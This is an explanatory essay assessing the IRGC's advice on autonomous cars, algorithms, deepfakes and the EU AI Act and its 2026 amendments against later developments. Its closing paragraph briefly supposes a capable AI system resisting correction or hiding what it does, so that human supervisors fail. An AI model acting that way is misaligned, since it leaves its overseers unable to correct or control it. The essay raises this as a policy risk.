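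*Risk and Opportunity Governance of Autonomous Cars* (2016), the IRGC's background paper for Zurich, draws on Kalra's talk but warns that releasing cars before they are better than the average driver could cause more crashes and halt their development. The London discussion had exposed another weakness in Kalra's argument, which depends on learning from crashes and near misses. According to the conference report, regulators had little or no capacity to monitor the cars closely or adapt their rules. After Zurich, the IRGC suggested making exceptions to existing rules while experience accumulated, and writing new laws later.

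The Uber crash shows how this can go wrong, since the company was testing on public roads and its human safeguard failed. The EDPS also cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Developers learn from such crashes about conditions missing from their training data, but the crashes seriously harm people who may never have agreed to take part.

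Morgan and colleagues repeated Kalra's argument in 2025 without naming Kalra or giving any crash figures. Good figures could show whether a driverless taxi service's cars now crash less than people do, but not whether releasing them earlier would have made them safe sooner. To test that, researchers would have to compare places that admitted the cars early with places that waited, and find out whether the companies learned anything they could not have learned with an attentive driver on board. Until someone does this, the case for early release remains a reasonable conjecture.

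### Adapting instead of stopping

The 2018 report ends with a similar preference for learning along the way. The IRGC thought people might be overestimating the short-term effects of algorithms and underestimating the long-term ones. It saw no need for a one-time decision such as a moratorium, and preferred rules that could change with the technology. But it said that where the damage might be irreversible, adaptive rules need very careful design, so that people stay in control and can stop the process.

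The IRGC gave this exception a single sentence and didn't say which uses it covered. Switching off a surveillance program is easy, but that doesn't help someone the authorities have already killed or imprisoned by mistake. The exception also depends on human control, which the rest of the report shows to be unreliable. If supervisors often can't step in, the protection has to come before an algorithm's release, as with gene drives, through independent tests or bans on certain uses.

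A moratorium can also be revisited. At the London conference, Granger Morgan recommended sunset rules, which expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew them. A government could suspend a dangerous use for two years under such a rule, fund research in the meantime and then decide again, which would be as adaptive as anything the IRGC proposed.

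## What did it advise on deepfakes and European AI law, and how has the advice held up?

The IRGC was more willing to recommend firm legal limits for deepfakes than for algorithms. In September 2019 it brought together experts in law, technology, media, policy and business for two days at Swiss Re's conference centre near Zurich. The policy brief *Forged Authenticity* (Collins, 2019) reports their discussion and makes fifteen suggestions. Deepfake videos were then only two years old, and the first ones put celebrities' faces into pornographic films. The brief cites a count of 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, 96% of them pornographic.

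### Whom to protect first

Collins sorted the possible harms by type and by victim. A deepfake can damage a reputation, cost money or distort a decision, and the victim can be an individual, an organisation or society. Across the three types, harms to individuals include sexual intimidation, extortion and attacks on politicians, while harms to organisations include a damaged brand, insurance fraud and fabricated evidence in court. For society, Collins listed lost trust, manipulated elections and deliberately stoked panic without separating them by type.

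Collins set priorities by asking how severe each harm is, how widely it spreads and how well the victim can withstand it. Individuals ranked high because a fake sexual video can hurt someone badly for years, and many people lack the money or emotional reserves to recover. Society also ranked high, because the damage is spread so thinly that nobody may suffer enough to force a response, and governments have no simple way to restore lost trust. One danger to society is the "liar's dividend", where a dishonest politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist.

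Collins was less worried about companies, because many already have staff and procedures for dealing with fraud and bad publicity. Faked photographs of damaged cars might reduce insurers' margins, but insurers could adjust their existing checks. No insurer would be at a competitive disadvantage unless the fakes affected it much more than the others.

Deepfake fraud against companies has since grown well beyond the cases the IRGC knew about. *Risk governance and the rise of deepfakes* (Collins and Ebrahimi, 2021) cited a chief executive who sent €220,000 to a fraudster in 2019 after hearing a faked voice. In 2024 the engineering company Arup confirmed that an employee in Hong Kong had transferred about US$25 million, roughly a hundred times as much, after a video call with faked colleagues. Arup said the theft had not affected its financial stability, which fits Collins's view that large companies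 can absorb such losses.

A loss like that could ruin a small firm or a household. Collins listed scams against individuals but based the case for putting individuals first mainly on sexual images. The argument applies equally to a pensioner who sends their savings to a scammer using a grandchild's cloned voice.

Nobody can add up these losses properly unless police, banks and insurers record which frauds involved a deepfake. Keeping such records was one of Collins's most practical suggestions. Organisations that already log fraud, harassment or cyber-attacks would note whether a deepfake played a part, and one trusted body in each country would collect the anonymised records. A separate reporting system would follow only if these records showed enough cases to justify one. The scheme would be cheap, but it relies on victims and officials recognising a deepfake, so it would undercount the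 most convincing ones.

### The law catches up on sexual deepfakes

Collins saw a strong case for legal restrictions where lawmakers could define the harm carefully. Even if the culprits were hard to catch, such laws would show what a society will accept. Broader bans would be more likely to conflict with free speech. In 2019 a few governments were starting to act. Virginia had extended its law on sexual harassment to deepfakes, California had banned deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election, and China was about to ban fake news made with the technology.

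The EU now has a ban of the kind Collins favoured. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

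The ban covers apps built for "nudifying" photographs. A company that sells a general image generator also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the company has no adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make the images. Cartoons and edits that only sharpen an existing intimate picture are exempt. These limits follow Collins's advice to define the harm narrowly, but the ban is too new to know how well it works.

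Collins also asked whether people could have a right to get images of themselves taken down, much as copyright holders can with their work. A more radical idea was for platforms to blur every face until the person agreed to show it. The United States adopted a limited version of the first idea in its Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims still have to find the images, and copies may already be on sites that ignore American law.

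Lawmakers have therefore acted most firmly where a victim can come forward. The AI Act mainly offers labels to address the wider loss of trust, which Collins ranked just as high. Collins had warned that such diffuse harm might not provoke much of a response. But the IRGC proposed no way to measure lost trust, so it is hard to tell whether harm to society should have ranked above harm to companies.

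### Spotting fakes or proving what is real

Many deepfakes in 2019 came from generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and both improve by competing. A better detector could therefore help train a better generator. For example, researchers once identified fake videos by their unnatural blinking, until forgers' programs began to produce natural blinking. Newer generators mostly work differently, but forgers can still test their fakes against any detector they can obtain.

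Collins wanted research on detection to continue anyway, because it could force out all but the most sophisticated forgers. Two years later Collins and Ebrahimi were more pessimistic, calling the race "unwinnable beyond the short term". In a contest organised by Facebook and others, the best of 35,000 detection algorithms was right only 65% of the time. They added that even a detector with 99.9% accuracy would miss a huge number of deepfakes, because people were uploading 720,000 hours of video to YouTube every day.

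The bigger problem would probably be false alarms. Suppose that 1% of those hours are deepfakes and that the detector is right 99.9% of the time about both real and fake video:

- Deepfakes missed: 7,200 × 0.001 ≈ 7 hours a day
- Genuine video wrongly flagged: 712,800 × 0.001 ≈ 713 hours a day

A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would lose about a hundred hours of real video for every hour of deepfakes it missed.

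Collins and Ebrahimi put more hope in recording provenance, meaning where a picture or video came from and how people have changed it. They pointed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, led by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, which attaches certified information about a file's source and history to the file. A newspaper could then prove a photograph was genuine instead of trying to prove others were fake.

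The AI Act requires companies to mark what their AI systems generate in a form that computers can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Marking helps with content from companies that obey the law, but a fraudster can use a tool that leaves no mark. Collins saw the same weakness in a 2019 American bill that would have required watermarks. If people come to assume that unmarked video is real, marking could make such fraud easier.

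Neither approach would necessarily have stopped the Arup fraud, since an employee on a video call has little time to check a file's history. Collins's idea of secure digital processes fits that case better. The finance director's device would confirm that it was connected to the chief executive's device before anyone spoke, so the director would not have to rely on a familiar face or voice.

### Nine recommendations for Europe

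The IRGC's advice on AI law came out of the EU-funded Trigger project. Collins drafted nine recommendations for a project report in 2021, and Florin (2022), in *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems*, restated them the following February. In brief, they were:

1. Treat automated decisions on critical matters as high-risk when they lack proper human oversight.
2. Be clear about which rules rest on principles and which on evidence of risk, and make the principles specific enough for developers to apply.
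3. Consider precaution for some uses of AI.
4. Regulate AI by its field of use.
5. Invest in technology that protects privacy and earns trust.
6. Define ethical red lines through a transparent process.
7. Explain what "digital sovereignty" means and what it would cost.
8. Balance public law against private standards and codes of conduct.
9. Decide how to work with other powers, above all the United States and China.

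Much of this resembles the AI Act, but that doesn't show that the IRGC influenced it. The Commission had already said in a February 2020 white paper that it wanted to focus on high-risk uses, and it published its proposal for the Act in April 2021, about a month after the IRGC's report. By 2022 Florin was endorsing the proposal's approach to high-risk systems, fields of use and red lines.

In her eighth recommendation, Florin said she expected the Act to be perhaps even harder to implement than the EU's data protection law, and that officials would have to think carefully about what to leave to standards and codes. Her forecast has held up well. The Act relies on European standards bodies to spell out what companies must do. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they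 had published one standard, on quality management.

The missing standards are one of the main reasons the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. The IRGC's advice on these systems can therefore only be compared with rules that companies don't yet have to follow.

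### Fields of use and general-purpose models

Florin argued that risks and benefits come from what people do with a technology, so lawmakers should regulate its uses instead of allowing or banning the technology itself. The IRGC had leaned towards this view since its 2018 report on algorithms. The Act mostly takes this approach. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery, while most other uses face few or no rules.

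The Omnibus takes this further by moving AI in machines out of the Act's main requirements and into the existing machine safety law, which the Commission must update with equivalent protections by August 2028. Lawmakers also told the Commission to identify other products whose own safety laws already protect people as well as the Act does.

General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, don't fit this scheme. Other companies can build them into many kinds of products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, but the Council and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations. It regulates the models by their capabilities, whatever people use them for.

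This exception makes sense because only the developer can retrain a model or test it thoroughly before release. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model, and the regulator for each field can check how its own organisations use it. But if AI were regulated only by field of use, every regulator would have to deal separately with a flaw that the developer could have fixed once.

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Developers of these models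 must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The IRGC, by contrast, saw the danger in the connections within a system. A faulty update to scan-reading software shared by a whole region's hospitals would be a systemic risk in the IRGC's sense but not in the Act's, because the software isn't a powerful general-purpose model. A model that could help one person make a biological weapon may carry systemic risk under the Act, even if the damage wouldn't spread through a network of organisations. The two meanings overlap when thousands of products depend on one powerful model and share its faults.

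The Act uses computing power as a measure of danger, a weakness that the IRGC's advice would have avoided. The measure is crude because a smaller model can be harmful in the wrong hands and a large one can be harmless in a narrow product. But the advice offered no alternative for models whose uses nobody can list in advance. The Omnibus widens the exception by giving the EU's AI Office sole supervision of many systems whose maker also built the underlying model, although national authorities keep some specialised fields.

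### Oversight, precaution and red lines

Under Florin's first recommendation, a system would be high-risk if it decided important matters without proper human oversight. The Act first classifies a system by its purpose, then requires human oversight if the system is high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants is therefore normally high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice. The Act's approach is better because, under the recommendation, an employer could try to escape regulation by having a recruiter approve the program's rankings, and the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment suggests that the recruiter may not correct the program's bias.

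But the Act's list also has gaps. Florin gave the example of a hospital scheduling program that fails to flag an urgent case. The Act lists emergency triage as high-risk but not routine scheduling, so the IRGC's broader rule could cover a danger that the list omits. Her other example, self-driving cars, falls mostly under separate vehicle laws.

Florin proposed that developers take precautions against harm until there is enough evidence that a technology won't cause severe harm, or until techniques exist to prevent it. She thought this might suit some uses of AI because digital products can spread faster than researchers can study them. She didn't say which uses or how much evidence would be enough, the questions on which regulators and companies are most likely to disagree.

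The Act is precautionary in one respect, since makers of high-risk systems will have to meet its requirements before selling them. But the Omnibus weakens this. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers after the rules begin in December, without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Most software changes often enough to limit the exemption's effect, but it still gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements, which is the opposite of what Florin wanted.

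The EU has gone further on red lines. The Act now bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on sexual deepfakes, is new. Lawmakers added it under a provision for keeping the bans under review, because such systems had come into wide use after the Act was passed. This is close to the planned adaptive regulation the IRGC had long recommended.

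Florin's example of a possible red line was a weapon that selects and kills people by algorithm, but the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and neither did the proposal she praised. Her advice was also slightly inconsistent. The sixth recommendation would rule out some uses regardless of their benefits, whereas under the first, regulators would decide case by case when a ban would sacrifice large benefits. They would need to know which principle takes priority before they could apply either.

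### Does such advice slow innovation?

Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that some people thought the IRGC slowed innovation, especially on global AI governance, where some technical experts felt current rules already held AI back. They name no experts and give no examples, and the complaint seems to be about regulation in general more than anything the IRGC wrote. They reply that the aim was to deal with risks before it was too late to act.

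Florin gave a better answer, which was that precaution can steer innovation as well as restrain it. If developers have to prevent harm before they can sell a product, they have a reason to invent better ways of protecting privacy or avoiding discrimination. This works best when developers know what they have to achieve. To comply with the ban on sexual deepfakes, for example, companies can clean their training data, train models to refuse requests for such images and filter the results. A company that finds a more reliable filter gains an advantage over its competitors.

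The argument fails for the rules on high-risk systems. Without standards, a small company can spend money on lawyers and paperwork that does little to improve its technology, and still not know whether its product complies. The European Union admits in the Omnibus that delayed standards and missing national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus mostly delayed the rules instead of fixing them. Philip Haynes, in *EU AI Act implementation*, published by the AI research project ALFIE, describes the changes as part of a debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness against public protection. If Raposo is right, new standards won't be enough and lawmakers will have to cut the requirements. Companies' experience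 after December 2027 should help settle this, if someone compares the harm the rules prevent with the products they delay.

### Advanced AI

Morgan and colleagues' list of IRGC publications, which runs to 2023, has no title on general-purpose models or on people losing control of advanced AI. The IRGC came closest to the first subject in the deepfake brief. Collins mentioned GPT-2, an early language model whose full release OpenAI had delayed for months because it feared misuse, and warned that students might hand in papers written by machines. This was a good prediction three years before ChatGPT, but Collins treated GPT-2 as a tool for faking text and did not discuss what would follow if one model could do many kinds of work. The next clear sign of interest came in April 2023, three months before the Center closed, when Florin briefly expressed worry about generative AI.

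On control, the IRGC wrote about people who could not act in time to stop a trading program or a car, and about weapons that choose their own targets. These are failures of supervision over systems with a fixed task. A capable AI system might also resist correction or hide what it is doing, so a human supervisor could fail even with plenty of time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The other three are cyber-attacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
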